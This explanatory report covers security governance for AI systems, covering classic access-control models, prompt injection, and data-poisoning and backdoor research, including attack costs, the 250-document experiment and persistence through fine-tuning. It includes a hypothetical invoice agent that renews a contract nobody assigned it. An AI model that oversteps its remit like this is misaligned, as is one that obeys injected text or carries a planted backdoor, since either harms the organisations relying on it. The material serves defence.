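# Security governance for AI systems: data poisoning, variable outputs and the identity of autonomous agents

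## What does security governance assume about data, software and users?

Security governance is the set of rules, roles and decisions through which an organisation protects its information and the computer systems that hold it. Staff classify information by the harm its loss or alteration would cause. Administrators control who may read it, change it or act on it. Someone senior then reviews the remaining risk and either accepts it or keeps the system from running. Banks, hospitals and armies all do some version of this, and much of the theory dates from the 1970s.

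That theory was developed for stored files, programs that people wrote line by line, and users with passwords. Organisations now apply it to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, can give different answers to the same question, and work with their own credentials. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission to the US government from the AI search company Perplexity, argue that many existing protections suit narrow and largely predictable software but not always these systems. How much of the existing practice still works depends on whether its assumptions hold for AI systems.

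### Assets, threats and risk

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) uses a payroll to illustrate the three classic objectives of information security. Confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary. Integrity keeps the employee from changing their own salary. Availability means the pay goes out on time.

The glossary of ASPR, the US health-emergency agency, defines an asset as anything of value to an organisation, including people and computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. It describes risk as typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Simply multiplying the two gives the same result for a fraud that costs €1 million once in a hundred years and one that costs €10,000 every year,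 though most finance directors would treat them differently.

Controls such as locks, passwords and second signatures lower the likelihood or impact of harm. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. In the US federal government, this step is called authorisation to operate. A senior official reads the assessment of a system, decides whether it may run, and accepts the residual risk on the agency's behalf. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba of the research contractor MITRE, describes an Air Force project whose engineers had to validate formally that a computer enforced its protection policy before "the appropriate authority" could certify it for classified information. In both cases the official relies on evidence gathered before the approval, so the system that runs next month has to be the same,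 in the ways that matter, as the one the assessors examined.

### Labels and the direction of flow

A classification label marks how sensitive or trustworthy data is, which determines how people and programs may handle it. Governments use ordered levels, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and add categories for particular projects or subjects. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, Top Secret with category A dominates Secret with category A, but if the Secret label has category B instead, neither dominates the other.

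Information combined from two sources takes the higher of their classification levels and the categories of both, so a report that draws on a Secret file and an Unclassified one is Secret. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a system called ADEPT that automatically gave every output file the highest classification it had encountered among the inputs.

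Labels matter because permission lists alone do not stop copying. In an example from Sandhu, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and it secretly copies what Dick opens into a new file that Harry can read. This violates no permission, because the editor runs with Dick's rights, as his programs normally do. Software with a hidden second purpose is called a Trojan horse.

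*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the formal work on this problem. The Bell-LaPadula model compares the label of a running program with the label of the file it tries to open. A program may read a file only if its own label dominates the file's (no read up), and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates its own (no write down). Suppose Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances and Harry does not. If Tom uses an editor to copy a Secret file, the copy is also Secret, and Harry's programs cannot read it.

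The rule against writing down applies to programs but not to people, which matters for AI agents. Someone with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because the organisation trusts its human users to keep secrets out of it. The organisation does not trust programs in the same way, since they may contain Trojan horses. The person must therefore log in at the Unclassified level to write the memo, so that the software running in that session cannot read anything Secret.

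Secrecy labels do not protect the accuracy of data. Under Bell–LaPadula, an Unclassified program may write to a Secret file and corrupt it. Biba gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless applications need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single level can express both requirements. Biba therefore proposed a separate integrity label, which reflects the damage that sabotage of the data would do, and reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules for it. A program may not read data of lower integrity than its own (no read down) or write to data of higher integrity (no write up).

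| Model | A program may read a file if | A program may write to a file if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | program's level ≥ file's level | program's level ≤ file's level |
| Biba (integrity) | program's level ≤ file's level | program's level ≥ file's level |

Biba's rules are mathematically equivalent to Bell and LaPadula's. Sandhu pointed out that turning the integrity scale upside down converts the first set into the second. Several products for the military market have enforced both at once.

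The ban on reading down guards against false data, which can make a sound program do harm without anyone touching its code. Biba listed supplying such data among the threats to integrity. Biba also acknowledged that the strict ban puts a great many files out of a program's reach, so the 1977 report set out alternatives. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but it drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read and can no longer change anything above that level. Under the ring policy, it may read anything and keep its level, provided that its programmers have built in checks on what it reads. Most business software in effect follows the ring policy. For example, a payment program can accept a web form from a stranger because its code checks that the amount is a number and that the account exists.

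Both models have gaps. A Secret program can signal to an Unclassified one without a shared file, for instance by varying how much memory it uses, and Sandhu put such "covert channels" outside the scope of these models. Biba's proofs also hold only if someone assigned the labels properly.

### Who may do what

Organisations grant permissions to principals within the limits that labels set. A principal is any person, program or agent to which a system can attribute actions and grant permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising means granting a principal access.

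The simplest access control scheme attaches to each file a list of the principals who may use it. Large organisations find such lists hard to maintain. With role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to a job, such as accounts clerk, and people gain those permissions when they start the job and lose them when they leave it. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a clerk may approve an invoice if it is from the clerk's own region, it is for less than €5,000 and it is a working day. For both role-based and attribute-based control, somebody must be able to write down beforehand what the work requires.

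Saltzer and Schroeder also collected eight design principles, two of which appear in nearly all later practice. Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. It is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves auditors with fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is therefore suspect, because the system may go on admitting someone whose authority has since lapsed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

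### Models and agents

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. In training, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights, often many billions of them, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer its developers want. The weights then usually stay fixed until the developer issues a new version.

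The context, meaning the text a model receives when it runs, changes from one use to the next. It includes instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. Developers can mark which parts of the context come from the user and which come from elsewhere, but Li and colleagues note that models do not reliably keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. This makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, content the model reads contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might contain text that directs a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker.

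An agent is a model run in a loop, and a tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call to read data or act. Ordinary software around the model, known as a harness, sends it the context. The model returns text, which may be a request to use a tool, for example to look up a vendor. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or some limit stops the run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not in itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

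Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that users typically give an agent a goal instead of a sequence of steps, and the agent chooses its operations as it gathers information. Two ways of reaching the same goal may access different files and send data to different companies, and permission for one does not necessarily cover the other.

### An agent that pays invoices

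A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle its supplier payments. The agent reads 10,000 invoices a month from email and checks them against the company's contracts and a vendor database. It can make payments up to a limit.

OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process invoices. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices unusual details and decides whether to ask someone. The program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and adapts when information is missing. This adaptability is why a company would want an agent, but it also causes the problem in the guide's example. An agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is approved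 and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts.

The classic flow rules fit the invoice agent badly. Its invoices come from outside and deserve a low integrity label, while payments deserve a high one. Under Biba's strict policy, an agent at the payment level may not read invoices, and an agent at the invoice level may not make payments. Under the low-water mark policy, the agent would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened its first email. The remaining option, the ring policy, relies on the program's own checks, but here a model does much of the checking, and it may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. Secrecy rules cause similar trouble. Once the agent has read a confidential contract, Bell–LaPadula forbids it to send an ordinary email to a supplier. A human clerk does this every day, which Bell–LaPadula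 permits on the assumption that people can be trusted.

### Three assumptions

Classification, access control and risk acceptance assume that data is inert, that software will keep behaving as it did in testing, and that a valid credential identifies a responsible actor with predictable intent. None of these assumptions was ever quite true, even for ordinary software and human staff.

Classification normally accounts for the risk that a document will leak or be wrong, but not the risk that it will change how a system behaves. Conventional software has long had trouble with this risk because computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and Li and colleagues trace a family of attacks to that design. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a name, and carelessly written software executes it. Keeping commands and data strictly apart is a good remedy,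 but a language model has no such clean division, because plain text in its context can act as code. For the invoice agent, every invoice is both a record to check and a possible set of instructions. Training data can also change how a model behaves. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from or later retrieves so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. A sensitivity label on a training file does not record how the file could affect the model's behavior.

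Every authorisation to operate depends on the assumption about testing. Biba stated it explicitly: integrity policies presume that some outside body has already found the system to behave properly, and are meant to keep anyone from corrupting it afterwards. Tests were never a strong guarantee of that premise. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes which open an unwanted path to data go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper access. In penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, users could always construct programs that reached information they had no right to. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal, so proving that a system achieves it requires someone to have thought of every threat.

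Still, the weakness of testing conventional software was mostly incomplete coverage. Conventional programs sometimes misbehave unpredictably, for example when two processes collide, but an input that broke a program once usually broke it again, so engineers could repair the fault and confirm the repair. Language models are often nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. An invoice agent that rejected a forged invoice during the assessment may later pay an identical one. A passed test is therefore evidence about how often the agent fails. If an agent processes ten thousand invoices a month and mishandles one in a thousand, it will mishandle about ten a month.

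The assumption about credentials was probably the weakest from the start. In the access-control models that Sandhu described, every running program traces back to one human user, and every human has exactly one identity. Sandhu added that real systems often broke the one-identity rule, and that people shared accounts because sharing files properly was inconvenient. For Saltzer and Schroeder, the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Harry's text editor creates a related problem by using Dick's credential for Harry's purpose.

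Organisations could live with this because, as Li and colleagues note, most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people work slowly. Conventional programs mostly follow paths that their developers fixed in advance. By contrast, an agent acts at machine speed on authority delegated by the company, the threat of dismissal does not restrain it, and its next step depends on a context that strangers partly wrote. OpenAI notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment, within its limit, to a supplier's new bank account. The bank receives a valid credential and a permitted amount, but neither shows whether the new account number came from the vendor database or from hidden text in an email.

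## How does data poisoning work, and how much of it does an attacker need?

Even if the company with the invoice agent guards every record it owns, strangers could have tampered with the model it runs. The model learned its behaviour from text, much of it from public web pages, which anyone can publish. The risk depends on how much text an attacker has to plant and whether its effects survive developers' filtering and further training.

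### How an example becomes behaviour

During training, each adjustment of a model's weights makes the next token in the training text, a word or piece of a word, slightly more probable. The calculation does not depend on who wrote the text, so it works the same way for an attacker's page as for a chemistry textbook.

An attacker could publish pages in which an unusual phrase always comes before a burst of nonsense. Training on each page shifts the model's weights slightly towards producing nonsense after that phrase. Ordinary pages do little to undo this because hardly any of them contain the phrase. The result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present.

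Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions do not contain the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a backdoored model on eight standard benchmarks and found every score within one percentage point of the original model's. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect, so a tester who came close to guessing it might still miss the backdoor.

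Some poisoning has no trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also covers attacks that lower a model's overall performance, for instance by attaching wrong labels to training examples. An attacker can plant falsehoods about a medicine or a company, which the model then repeats to anyone who asks about it. Testers can find these falsehoods without knowing a secret phrase, but only if they ask about the right medicine or company.

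### Where the poison goes in

Most of a model's training is pretraining on an enormous collection of text, largely from the public web. To poison this data, an attacker has to publish something that a web crawler collects and the developer's filters let through. The effect is then in the weights of every copy of the model and may carry over into products that other companies build on it. Taking down the page afterwards does not change a model already trained on it.

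Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often gather this data, so an attacker might poison it by working for one, though researchers have studied this route less. Poisoning at this stage also changes the weights, but the developer can return to the version before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again with clean examples.

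A company that downloads a finished model also gets whatever the supplier trained into it. Some companies then train such models further. Cursor, which makes coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on another developer's Kimi K2.5, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A company that does this controls the later training but has to trust the supplier for the earlier training.

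Many systems also search a store of documents when a question comes in and add the best matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Poisoning the store doesn't change the model's weights. A poisoned document can affect any user whose question retrieves it, until someone deletes it. The folder of supplier contracts that the invoice agent consults could be such a store.

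Agents may also save notes for later use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists across sessions. If a false note about a supplier's bank account gets into persistent memory, the agent may act on it every month until somebody finds it.

A one-off prompt injection influences an agent only through the context of the run in which the agent reads it. Later runs start without it unless the agent reads the same content again, but any payment it caused has still been made. Kim and colleagues treat injection through web pages or documents as an attack open to outsiders, and model and memory poisoning as attacks that require access to the agent's internal parts. This distinction is less clear when an agent writes its own notes. A hidden instruction in an email could tell the agent to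 save a false bank account, which would turn a single injection into lasting memory poisoning.

| Entry point | What the attacker must reach | How long the effect lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web pages that developers collect | The life of the model, and perhaps of models built on it | Retraining on clean data; further training sometimes weakens it |
| Fine-tuning or feedback data | A smaller, usually private dataset | The life of the fine-tuned model | Returning to earlier weights and fine-tuning again |
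| Retrieval store | A document that the system can search | As long as the document stays in the store | Deleting the document and any copies |
| Saved memory | The memory itself, or content the agent saves to it | Every session that recalls the note | Deleting the note |
| One-off prompt injection | Content that the agent reads | One run, apart from the actions taken in it | Keeping the content out of the context |

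### The 250-document experiment

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is a huge amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

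The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

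The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of genuine text, followed by this trigger and several hundred random tokens. Researchers can measure gibberish in a model that has had no fine-tuning, though most attackers would want a different behaviour.

To test the backdoor, the team gave the models 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of their outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, and it is very high for random text. A rise of 50 with the trigger already meant visibly damaged output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. When the team used 500, all four sizes learned the backdoor at nearly the same point in training, although the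 largest model had by then been trained on far more clean text.

Other behaviours followed the same pattern. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

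They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise this rate above 80% for the language switch, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset gets larger. They warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well.

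The study tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial models. It also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the realistic fine-tuning and safety training that come before release. According to Anthropic's summary, more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety rules, had already proved harder to plant than gibberish.

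### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. Suppose a developer's security policy limits unvetted text to 0.001% of the training data. The table applies this hypothetical limit to the smallest and largest models in the experiment.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
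| Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Tokens that a 0.001% limit allows | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
| Poisoned documents that fit within the limit | about 71 | about 1,550 |

The rule works for the small model because it allows only 71 poisoned documents, and an attack with 100 failed. For the large model, it allows six times as many as the attacker needs. A developer who kept the same policy while moving to larger models would allow more poisoned documents each time. The experiment did not test a model trained on ten trillion tokens, but if 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about four of every hundred million training tokens.

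Spot checks have the same problem. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the larger model's training data holds about 260 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. A useful limit would have to apply to the number of documents any one outsider can get into the data, however large the collection is.

### Getting into the training data

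Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting particular pages into a particular dataset, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that poisoning a dataset is sometimes cheap. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can serve anything from it. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few such domains, served no altered images, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have corrupted. In a separate simulation on their own machines, replacing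 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The same researchers found a weakness in datasets built on Wikipedia, which use periodic snapshots taken at predictable times. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even after they correct the live page. After the researchers reported their findings, six of the ten datasets they had studied added checks that a downloaded file matches the original.

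Wikipedia is a tiny part of modern training data, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections across the web. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages instead of live sites and followed them through an openly published filtering process. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

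0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 comments, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The real number is probably higher, because many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not reveal. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poison as the documents in the 250-document experiment, and the same threshold may not apply. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, but the advertisement text never reached the extracted data.

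### Retrieval stores need far less

An attacker who can add text to a retrieval store only needs it to rank among the few documents that the search returns for one question, not to outweigh a whole training set. In the *PoisonedRAG* (2024) experiments, adding five malicious texts per targeted question to a store of about 2.7 million clean texts produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

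The attacker has to anticipate the question, and the text only has an effect when the search finds it. This is not much of an obstacle with the invoice agent, because anyone can guess that it will look up a supplier's bank details.

### Which harms have experiments shown?

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that is harder to spot than gibberish by placing false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. According to *AI Poisoning*, an iAfrica news report on this and related research, the smallest effective dose is 0.001% of training tokens, which does not lower scores on standard benchmarks. The supplementary data of the *Nature Medicine* study show that names of specific medicines are among the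 rarest medical terms in The Pile. This probably helps an attacker, because there is less genuine text to outweigh the false.

The most serious result so far concerns agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

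Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would need to do nothing more after planting the poison. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the command. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

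| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A share of 0.1% meant about half a million poisoned documents, which would take a major campaign to plant. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of tasks, and that figure comes from a single training run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. So the 250-document result does not extend to a harmful action by a finished agent, at least not with this trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test the most worrying case, the far more effective file-path trigger at the lower doses.

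### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues found that further training can often weaken a backdoor. The one in their Llama model almost disappeared after enough fine-tuning on clean examples. They also simulated safety training on models with a backdoor that made them switch to German, using examples in which a German question receives an English answer. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. But these examples dealt directly with the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot target it as precisely.

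They describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in Anthropic's models survived safety training, especially in larger models, but that team had planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, not through pretraining data.

The 2026 experiments on pretraining gave conflicting results on whether larger models keep more of the poisoning's effect after clean training. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand over its rival. Poisoning raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, and clean fine-tuning cut that gain to 2.6 points. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Hu and colleagues tested agents and found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Three stages of clean training hardly weakened the file-path trigger in their largest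 model.

The difference in targets may explain this. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations affects how a model talks about many subjects, so it can erase a general preference. It is much less likely to change a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains. If so, routine training is least likely to remove the narrow backdoors that suit an attacker best. However, all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the trend could change at larger sizes.

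Zhan and colleagues studied backdoors that a supplier has put into a finished model. Their backdoor made a coding agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. It worked every time at first, but fine-tuning on clean data reduced its success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, the rates were 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the change from 7% to 8% is a single case, too small to be meaningful.

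A malicious supplier can also make a backdoor more likely to survive the customer's training. When Zhan and colleagues adjusted the backdoored models for this purpose before release, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time in the smaller model and 36% in the larger after all the clean training. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore cannot count on that training to remove a backdoor.

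### How well do filters and detectors work?

Developers filter web text mainly for quality, so well-written falsehoods can pass. In tests by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments passed the filters almost as often as pages with the original ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed nonsense and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page and looking for comments that appear between crawls.

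Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked much better than poison written as sample conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format. With the file-path trigger, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of tasks and the conversations on 3.2%. The trigger was just a company's name in a file path, so a filter had no strange string to find. Because a small amount of poison can be enough, a filter that catches most poisoned documents may still miss enough for the attack to work.

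Souly and colleagues review several kinds of detector that look for a backdoor after training. Some search the input for odd strings, but false alarms are common because real data is full of them. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's internal workings, or compare those workings with those of known clean and backdoored models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* notes that defences applied after training rely on access to the weights and a small set of clean data. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no access to the weights and must depend on the provider for these defences.

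*PoisonedRAG* tested defences for retrieval, including rewording the input and flagging improbable text, and found them insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoned answers in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This also requires access to the inside of the model. For medicine, Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check does not depend on how the error got in, but it requires a field where somebody has already recorded the right answers.

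Ordinary benchmarks can sometimes help detect a poisoned model. The 30-billion-parameter model used by Zhan and colleagues solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before they planted their backdoor, and 6.7% afterwards. A customer who knew the clean model's score would have had good reason to reject the poisoned one. A more careful attacker would avoid such damage, as Hu and colleagues did. Their 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.3% on general benchmarks when clean and 58.5% when poisoned.

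Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. This argument is fair for developers but weaker for companies that buy models, which usually see neither the training data nor the results of any search through it. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, since even a perfectly hidden backdoor eventually has to issue its command.

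### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched two large image datasets for signs that someone had already used their expired-domain attack. They found no malicious case. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. The search was done in 2023 and covered only one method, so it is weak evidence of what has happened since.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on another kind of attempt, in which the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. The material may have reached the chatbots' answers through web search rather than training. The two routes would need quite different remedies, even though a user would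 see the same propaganda.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who publish corrupted material, hoping future models will learn from it. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from through changes people barely notice. According to TechRadar, large commercial models are difficult targets because their developers filter the data, but specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be more exposed because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

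Tampering with a downloadable model is easier still. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports in *Poisoning open AI models costs under $100* that Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, needed ten examples, less than an hour and under $100 to make an open model write code with a serious security hole. She had full control of the model, so she did not have to get poisoned examples into someone else's data. A criminal would still have to persuade people to use the altered version.

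Poisoning is therefore a practical threat, but how practical depends on the entry point. Planting a harmful action in a leading commercial model through the public web would take a great deal of text and some luck in getting past the filters, and published experiments have tested only much smaller models. A company that downloads a model from an unknown supplier runs a more immediate risk. The invoice agent is easiest to poison through its document store and saved notes, because suppliers send it new material every day and one false document about a bank account could be enough.

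## What has to be classified and protected when data shapes behaviour?

An organisation's asset inventory, the list of things it protects, now has to include the files that determine what an AI system does. A company could guard its databases and laptops well and still overlook the document store and saved notes through which an attacker can most easily poison its invoice agent. ISC2 (2026), which runs the CISSP examination for security professionals, has added the classification of training datasets, pre-trained models and weights to the examination's subjects.

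### An inventory for an AI system

| Asset | Protect first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Integrity | Poisoned examples can change every model trained on them |
| Test data | Secrecy | A supplier who knows the questions can train a model to pass |
| Weights | Secrecy for a private model, integrity for a public one | A thief gets the whole private model; an altered copy of a public one may contain a backdoor |
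| Fine-tuned variants | Secrecy | They may reproduce the organisation's own records |
| System instructions | Integrity | One edit affects every run |
| Retrieval index | Integrity | The agent treats what it finds there as fact |
| Agent memory | Integrity | A false note misleads every session that recalls it |
| Tool descriptions | Integrity | The model uses them to choose a tool and fill in its inputs |
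| Logs | Integrity | Investigators need an unaltered record of what the agent read and did |

The order of priorities can change with the use. A hospital that trains a model on patient records would put secrecy first for its training data. System instructions, the standing text that a company places at the start of the context, are a bad place for passwords and other secrets because users can often get a model to repeat them.

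Two of these assets also hold copies of other data. A retrieval index contains passages from the documents it covers, but loses the original permissions unless the indexing software copies them too. An agent's log may repeat every contract the agent has opened, so it needs a classification at least as high as that of the most sensitive contract.

Availability is not the top priority for any of these assets, but losing it can cause a different kind of failure. If the invoice agent cannot reach the vendor index, it should stop, because taking the account number from the invoice instead would let a fraudster exploit an ordinary outage.

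### Which label should a trained model carry?

Suppose the company trains one model on public web pages, internal manuals and secret plans to buy a competitor. If the model is given the highest label among its sources, as a report compiled from them would be, it is Secret even if very little of its training data is.

Governments already classify documents according to the material they draw on or carry. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) explains that a presentation paraphrasing Secret charts is itself Secret, even if it copies none of the images. Under US rules for government contractors, published in the eCFR, an email with a classified attachment takes the attachment's highest classification level, even if the email's own text is harmless.

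Under Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified*, staff who are unsure how to mark a file on a classified computer use the highest level for which the system is approved. An authorised reviewer then reads the file and can lower the marking. Nobody can review a model this way, because its weights are billions of numbers with no passages to read, so a cautious first label would in practice be permanent.

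Most companies use lists of permitted readers instead of formal classification levels. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for such lists: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it.

US policy leaves the question open. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the federal government, confirmed in a March notice that the existing handling rules apply to AI systems (ISOO, 2026). Staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment that lacks the right accreditation. The notice does not specify a label for a model trained on classified information.

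### How much can a model give away?

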